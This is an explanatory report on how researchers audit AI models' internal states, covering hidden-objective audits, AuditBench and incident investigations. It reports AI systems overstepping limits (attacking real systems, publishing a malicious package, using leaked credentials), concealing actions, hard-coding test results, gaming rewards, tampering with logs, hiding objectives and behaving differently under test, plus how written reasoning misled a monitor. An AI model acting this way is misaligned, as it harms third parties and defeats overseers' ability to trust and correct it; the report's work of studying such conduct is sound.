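Denamganaï proposes measuring directly whether someone who has only the description can pick out a true account of the conversation from false ones. He used 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a model wrote short true accounts of single aspects, such as what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example replacing "trademark" with "copyright". He kept a false version only if its new words didn't occur in the conversation and a judge model with the transcript preferred the true account regardless of which it saw first.

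A reader of the description then has to find the true account. The score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below it, with ties counting half, so pure guessing gives 0.5. A line-up can also give away the answer by itself, for instance if the altered accounts sound slightly odd. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from the wrong conversation. This gives a floor, and the result is how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the right evidence covers:

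gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With Qwen's descriptions, a judge model scored 0.615, which is 0.052 above the floor of 0.563. The largest possible gain was 0.437, so the descriptions achieved 12% of it, the figure mentioned earlier. Gemma's descriptions achieved about 25%, and the transcript 92–100%.

The descriptions did much better when the rivals described other conversations. On Qwen, the judge then scored 0.857, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. This fits how autoencoders learn, since the reward depends on rebuilding one activation and never on ruling out a close alternative. Operators often need to do the latter, for example to tell "the agent overlooked yen" from "the agent noticed that no test covers yen", which fit the same conversation and differ in one claim.

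Other methods didn't close the gap. On Gemma, an activation oracle's answers gave a gain of 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. The oracle might have done better if Denamganaï had asked it specific questions instead of "Describe this text" and had used a layer it was trained on. Some of the missing details may also be hard for any method to recover from a single activation, since a linear probe gained only 17% on Qwen. The comparison also favours the transcript, because a judge with the transcript selected the rivals. These line-ups measure how many details survive in a description, but they can't show whether the description adds anything to the transcript.

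Denamganaï's test with hints can show this because the transcript doesn't reveal whether a hint changed the model's answer. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while hints that made no difference usually pointed to a right one. Someone who knew the subject could therefore score 0.82 on one set of questions without any information about the model, so this shortcut had to be removed.

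When every hint pointed to a wrong option, readers of the descriptions gained at most 8%. On one such set, a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.84, although the set was small and the margin of error was wide. The descriptions also barely helped readers identify the kind of hint in the prompt, which was visible in the transcript.

### An audit with a hidden objective

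A method that gets details wrong can still be useful to an auditor who checks each lead. Some tests therefore measure whether a whole investigation succeeds. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model for such tests, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective.

Researchers first trained a language model on text that included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which are systems that score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate, and another was an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models, not just find the habits. According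 to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams succeeded.

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues used AI agents instead later that year. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the first autoencoder may have served mainly as an elaborate way to search incriminating training data.

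Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text without those documents. They gave both to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original audit. In this test, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions raised the agent's success rate from under 3% to 12–15% when it had no training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that attributed this to known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits, and it didn't reliably help the agent.

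The descriptions helped less when agents searched the right part of the training data. Agents that had only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so the descriptions added nothing. Agents that had all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from later training and searched mostly there. The descriptions did help these agents.

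The result partly depended on knowledge that a real auditor wouldn't have. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

It is also unclear where the information in the successful descriptions came from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues believe that the autoencoder's training brought out this latent knowledge. If so, a mention of reward models might come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activation, as in the tests with invented people. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two. An auditor who wants to know what a model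 has learned can use the lead either way, but the source matters to the payment company, which wants to know what its agent represented during one particular run.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model with one secret can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training the model not to confess. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. In another, which resembles what the payment agent may have done, the model hard-codes the expected test results when a coding problem is impossible and presents this as a complete solution.

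The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
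| The model writes the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| The investigator supplies the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The introspection adapters' 59% comes from a separate comparison, so it isn't directly comparable with the 58.0% here.

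Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. Some behaviours were exceptions. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the number of successful runs out of 16 rose from 1 to 8 with a sparse autoencoder and to 14 with an activation oracle, but two of the black-box tools reached 15.

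Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and then learned to imitate answers that didn't confess. It was 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and whose later training also penalised confessions. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Training a model against its activation-based reports could similarly make those reports less reliable.

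Some tools found the right evidence without helping the investigator. For a model that hard-coded test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coding. In other runs, tools distracted the investigator from better approaches. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. It also ignored some tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did so without the helper. To find out whether a report is useful, a developer therefore has to test it with the people or agents who will act on it.

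AuditBench doesn't show that operators don't need access to a model's internals. The behaviours it tests for appear in a model's outputs if an investigator finds the right prompt, which favours black-box tools. In an earlier audit, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The benchmark also tests for lasting tendencies, whereas the payment agent might have noticed the missing yen test only once.

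Even when an internal tool helps, it may do so by getting the model to reveal more rather than by reading its state accurately. The Pando benchmark is designed to separate these effects. According to Denamganaï, the benchmark's models have learned to explain themselves faithfully, to give no explanation, or to give a misleading rule.

### How far to trust a confident answer

A reliable measure of confidence would help an auditor decide which of many possible leads to check first. Torrielli and colleagues compared several confidence measures in their test with 20 secret words, collecting 6,000 answers for each measure from each of the four oracles.

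Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful information. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B answered "100" almost every time, although only 21.7% of its answers were right. On Qwen3.6-27B, stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

Asking the same question 20 times and using the most frequent answer's share as the confidence worked better than relying on the oracle's stated confidence. For a model hiding the word "blue", the Qwen3.6 oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but the agreement between samples was 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one. Across the four oracles, agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89 at the standard sampling setting. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the randomness of the sampling.

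Scoring all 20 possible words directly gave the best measure, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. Among the more confident half of the answers, at least nine in ten were right. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of possible answers, and may have no labelled examples either. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that such an auditor rank the free-form answers by confidence and check the top ones by hand.

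These figures apply to secret words, and accuracy varied about tenfold from one word to another. Agreement between an oracle's answers can also be misleading, because an oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem would be perfectly consistent and nearly always wrong.

### Blind spots for a particular concept

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that an oracle does worse if it trains on activations from the model it will examine. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained separate oracles on activations from the original model and from each of these versions.

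The oracle for the original model named the secret word 94% of the time when tested on versions that were trained only on the word game and gave hints freely. Oracles trained on a version with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a version with the same secret named it only 35% of the time. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracle tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

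A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could identify the missing word far more often than chance, so the word was still present inside the oracle. When the researchers removed the oracle's additional training from layers 18 to 23, the word became more likely to appear in the answer. The oracle had apparently learned to leave out something that was present throughout its training. It was also often confident in another word, so measuring its confidence might not reveal the problem.

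The study covers one small model and five words, and the differences were smaller on versions trained to refuse requests for the secret. Still, it gives developers a reason to keep an oracle trained on the pre-update model and compare its answers with a newer oracle's. If extra training made the payment agent's internal states represent tests all the time, an oracle trained on that agent might be the least likely to mention them.

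### From planted secrets to states that arise by themselves

Most of these tests use secrets that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than states that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, while a real problem might be more spread out. A planted secret also has an exact answer, such as "moon", whereas a real goal may be vague or conflict with others. But researchers often train their test models to hide the secret, and a real state might be hidden less carefully or not at all.

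The investigator's success rate was 51.3% on one group of AuditBench models and 22.2% on another, although the groups had the same behaviours and the investigator had the same tools. The groups differed both in how the researchers planted the behaviours and in how they trained the models not to confess them. Nobody knows which combination of methods best imitates a problem that arises by itself, so neither figure can serve as an estimate for real audits.

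The hint experiment tests something closer to an ordinary state, because the researchers didn't train the models to follow hints or conceal them. Descriptions that can help an auditor find a planted objective revealed almost nothing about the hint's effect, which is discouraging, though the result comes from two fairly small models. Other cases are encouraging. For example, descriptions led researchers to the cause of Claude's unexpected replies in Russian. But published case studies don't show how often the same method failed, so they can't provide a success rate.

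A developer could adapt the hint experiment to check reports on the payment agent. The developer would run the agent on many coding tasks, with and without a test for some special case, and record where the missing test changed the code. The next step would be to check whether the reports distinguish those runs from runs where the agent would have written the same code anyway. This would give an error rate for reports on whether gaps in the tests influenced the code, but not for reports on what the agent was planning or intending, and Denamganaï knows of no comparison run that could settle those.

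## Reports in use in audits, incident investigations and operators' displays

Developers already act on reports of their models' internal states, mostly without knowing how often such reports are wrong. The harm from an error depends on how the report is used. A false report that only sends an auditor to search the training data wastes some time, but one used to judge whether a model attacked a company knowingly or by mistake can lead the developer to choose the wrong remedy.

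### Audits before release

The descriptions linked Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data, which researchers could inspect. Their conclusion was then based on the data rather than the descriptions, and the developer knew what to repair.

In work on Sonnet 4.5, deleting the directions for words such as "fictional" led to some blackmail attempts, so an auditor can't assume that a clean result in a staged scenario would hold when the model treats a situation as real.

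Anthropic's researchers used activations to check Claude Mythos Preview's explanation of one of its own actions. The model had injected code into a file to give itself permission to edit something it shouldn't have had access to, then removed the traces and described this in a comment as innocent tidying. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and a verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic stressed that such cover-ups were extremely rare.

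Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence than a result from one, but someone who had read only the transcript might have used the same words, because the model had given itself a permission and deleted the evidence. A comparison with ordinary clean-ups, where the model had nothing to hide, would show how much the activations added to the transcript.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the same model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The rate was highest in scenarios such as resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy. Good behaviour in these scenarios, where it matters most, is therefore the weakest evidence of how the model would behave in use. The institute concludes that testing before release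 can't be the main means of control, and that staged deployment and monitoring of models in use should get more weight.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This was probably the most expensive decision made about the model. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding more and more disclaimers to collect a reward intended for honesty. Staff saw this in the model's ordinary output and didn't need its activations to make the decision.

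### What Claude Mythos 5 believed

Despite audits, Anthropic was unprepared for the behaviour of Mythos 5, a later model. Between July and September 2026, the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had to find data hidden on a fictional company's network. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

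Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model generally called the internet a simulation.

In July, Anthropic took that reasoning at face value and reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By the end of August, it was treating this as an open question. It wanted to know how far the models had worked out that the internet was real and whether they had knowingly ignored the signs, and it named inspecting their internal states as one way to find out. In September, Anthropic withdrew the July claim and wrote that it should not have made it "based solely on what Claude said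 it believed".

The strongest grounds for the withdrawal came from experiments on the model's behaviour. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect anyone real. Soon after it committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. It acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27% of the time, compared with 13%).

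Another experiment tested whether the model attacked because of its stated belief that the target was simulated. The researchers restarted runs from the point before the model committed to its plan, after editing the preceding output to make the network look more real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the belief had led the model to attack, weakening it should have reduced the attacks.

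Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing, even without a settled belief, may explain part of this. When the researchers reminded the model which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% if it was three turns old.

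The same approach supported the written account of another model, Opus 4.7, by showing that an assumption it had written down influenced its behaviour. The model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference to its behaviour, but a banner stating that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%.

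Anthropic then looked for signs of doubt in Mythos 5's activations. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the Template Lens showed words such as "probably" and "perhaps" elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Descriptions of the activations from a natural language autoencoder also suggested doubt. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19%) the autoencoder's output described the environment as real, although the surrounding text did not. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout of the payment company Stripe, while the description mentioned a real Stripe page.

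Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model had doubts it didn't write down. The verbalizer may also have recognised a real Stripe page by itself, whatever Mythos 5 had concluded. It started as a copy of Mythos 5 and lacks the context of the evidence, and in Anthropic's first experiment, copies that saw the evidence without that context judged most of it real. Anthropic could check this by having the verbalizer describe activations from an exercise on a network that really was simulated, and counting how often "real" still appears.

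The researchers also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 reported that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. They generated five sets of descriptions for each answer and flagged the answer if at least three sets showed signs of rationalisation at ten or more tokens. This flagged 103 answers, or 4%. One description was "building a justification for continuing". But an answer that argues the network is simulated is already a justification for continuing, so the description may only restate the text, as Anthropic acknowledges.

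A similar analysis examined an internal research model that often said it would not attack a real target, then carried on with its task anyway. The researchers flagged 10 of 210 such answers. For comparison, they also examined answers in which the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable signal. This comparison helps a little, but it doesn't rule out the innocent explanation, because answers that end in stopping contain no argument for going on.

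Of its methods, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is slightly odd, since the July mistake came from trusting written reasoning, but it is defensible if the researchers check the reasoning against experiments, as they did in September.

Anthropic's two main conclusions were that the models interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. Neither these conclusions nor the remedies depend on the activation findings. The remedies include new tests with impossible tasks, more training that rewards a model for accepting failure, and monitors that block escapes from a test environment.

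Activation methods also came late in the process. Anthropic first searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Reading activations on that scale would be infeasible with present autoencoders, so Anthropic used the text of the transcripts to choose which runs to examine closely.

### Investigators from outside

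OpenAI had a larger incident in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, during a hacking evaluation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked on the whole benchmark, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, partly by trying to tamper with logs.

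The investigators could not query the main model involved. According to passages from the full report that readers quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and stated that its own researchers had no access either. Without the model, investigators can't ask it follow-up questions, rerun it on an edited transcript or record its activations. They can only study the record of what the agents did and wrote.

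Such a record is better evidence that an agent had a motive than that it lacked one. An agent has little reason to invent a statement that it wants to trick the scorer. But the investigators' conclusion that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans depends partly on what the agents did not write, and written reasoning can leave out a motive. The investigators could not run the experiments that led Anthropic to revise its view of Mythos 5.

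The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, using about $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident, did most of the analysis. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocuous description. The analysing model did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators found no evidence of deliberate downplaying in either analysis, but anyone who read only these summaries would have been misled.

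OpenAI controlled the terms of access. The three investigators worked on its premises for six days in total and mostly examined events between 7 and 13 July. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their opening statement that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Some readers still objected to calling the work independent, since OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Others pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice for more data and experiments when the first visit was not enough.

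Anthropic has agreed to broader terms with METR for an investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. Anthropic's description of the agreement doesn't mention weights or activations. If METR gets neither, it can question the reasoning behind the figure of 44 actions in 234 but can't repeat the measurement. The same is true of outside readers, who can read the Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic has published.

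A separate incident shows how much an outside body can learn from behavioural experiments. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

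*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation of the case on behalf of AISI. The investigators used simulated replications and direct questions. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid justifications for treating its targets as simulated. Models from other companies gave similar results. The Mythos 5 results agree well with Anthropic's finding that making the danger more evident changed what the model wrote more than what it did.

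Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised an evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Reports on activations could help, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Researchers could suppress representations of being tested, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the improvement disappears.

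In March 2026, METR also reviewed a developer's own safety case, Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. It used an unredacted version of the report and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. METR (2026) also promised to update its review if changes to the public version affected its opinion.

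Reviewing a developer's evidence is useful but doesn't replace collecting evidence independently. Nearly all findings about the internals of commercial models come from developers who examined their own systems and chose which cases to publish. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones to find the motives behind them and how training produced those motives. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it would prefer independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, these investigations.

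### Displays for operators

Operators outside the laboratory need something quicker than an investigation. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a display beside the conversation that shows, in real time, how the system represents its user and itself. They compare it to a car's fuel gauge. The display might show the system's estimate of the user's gender or expertise, and whether the system is working in a fictional or factual mode or being deceptive.

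Their example of a hidden representation of the user comes from Portuguese, which often forces a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed. In one conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms, even when asked for help with clothes for a formal event, and switched to feminine ones when the user mentioned wearing a dress. A display could reveal such an assumption in any language, including English, where the user would not have noticed it.

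The proposal depends on the hypothesis that networks contain interpretable models of the world, which Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge is controversial. They argue that a display would be useful even if researchers could extract only a few such representations. Designers would still have to choose carefully which ones to show. If a coding assistant displayed an accurate estimate of its user's skill, some users would be reassured and others insulted. Automatic guesses about a user's gender raise further problems, even where they affect the answer.

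A malicious user could also watch the display while trying to push a chatbot into a harmful state. Viégas and Wattenberg think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk, much as a speedometer is worth having although it tempts some drivers to see how fast the car will go. They are less sure what to do about a system that learns to make the display show false readings, and call for more research.

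Calibration is the harder problem with the comparison. A car maker can check a fuel gauge by filling the tank, but nobody has an equivalent check for most of a model's beliefs and intentions. Suppose someone had watched a dial for "treats this network as real", based on the autoencoder's descriptions, while Mythos 5 worked. The dial would have moved at 44 of the 234 actions at which the model called its environment simulated, and stayed still at the rest. The observer couldn't have told whether the model was changing its mind, the dial was failing to detect a constant doubt, or the 44 readings were false.

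Viégas and Wattenberg's laboratory built TalkTuner, a prototype that Yida Chen and colleagues presented in 2024. It uses an open model's activations to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and displays the estimates beside the chat. Users can change an estimate and see how the answers change. Participants in a user study liked seeing the internal state and said it helped them notice biased behaviour and feel more in control.

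Unlike most operators, TalkTuner's users can tell when an estimate is wrong, because they know their own age and education. The payment company would have no such knowledge to check a dial labelled "fitting code to tests". A sense of control also isn't evidence of better decisions.

In 2025, Viégas and Wattenberg noted that the company Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce were developing displays of selected features of a chatbot, with controls for users. But the safeguards that reach Claude's operators mostly act on what the model does. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier checks proposed actions, blocks those that look dangerous, and gives the agent the reason. After three blocks in a row, the user has to decide whether to approve the action.

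Anthropic tested this classifier on the incident transcripts. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. An operator who sees such a block learns what the agent tried to do and the reason for the block, but not what the agent believed. The operator may not need to know that to refuse permission.

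### Do explanations improve decisions?

Explanations can make people feel better informed without improving their decisions. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, participants solved problems with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made participants more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The experiments tested explanations of single recommendations, not reports on an agent's goals, so the effect may differ for an operator who has logs and time to check them.

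In a similar test, the Mythos 5 transcript was read by an Anthropic monitor, an AI model that reviews transcripts after the fact for sabotage and unusual recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and the activity permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages and actions, the monitor flagged about 50% of them.

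Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In the internal research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't noticed and written down the harm it was causing. An explanation can reveal a fact that the actions don't show, but it can also make a visible problem seem acceptable. One practical response is to have one reviewer judge the actions alone and another judge them with the explanation, then look closely at any case where they disagree.

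Human reviewers can wrongly dismiss a correct alert. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated monitors had flagged flawed training tasks, some of which rewarded cheating. Reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. A developer that measures only the monitor's accuracy would miss such reviewer errors.

### The turn to practical aims

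Doubts about usefulness have also changed what researchers work on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a turn from trying to reverse-engineer how models compute to more practical work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the aim as research that can affect safety problems and be tested on today's models.

The team now chooses problems that it considers important for advanced AI to go well and where its skills give it an advantage. It measures progress on proxy tasks (measurable stand-ins for the real problem), such as finding a secret that researchers have planted in a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing, and developing more complex ones only after these have failed.

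Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 offers some support for this order of work. Editing transcripts and asking follow-up questions produced large effects that were fairly easy to interpret, while the more elaborate methods produced weak ones. The simpler methods established that the model's stated belief did not control its behaviour, but they could not establish what the model represented while it wrote that statement.

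Critics of the pragmatic turn worry that it will neglect research whose use nobody can foresee. One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. This is a fair warning against demanding a use for every project, although these examples leave out the many people whose curiosity led nowhere. The DeepMind team allows exploration but recommends setting a time limit, starting in a setting likely to be useful, and using a proxy task to check the results.

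*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that researchers compare interpretability methods with black-box methods that don't have the same overhead. It argues that the research that continues is then whatever does best in the comparison, which is not necessarily what produces understanding. The essay considers natural language autoencoders a failure on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts that an overseer hopes to detect.

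The complaint applies well to the findings on Mythos 5, since nobody can trace the 44 "real" readings to their source, but less well to the Russian replies, where a description nobody could trace still led researchers to faulty data they could inspect. A proxy task can measure how often a method produces such leads. It is much harder to design one to test whether Mythos 5 knew its victims were real, because nobody has the correct answer to score against.
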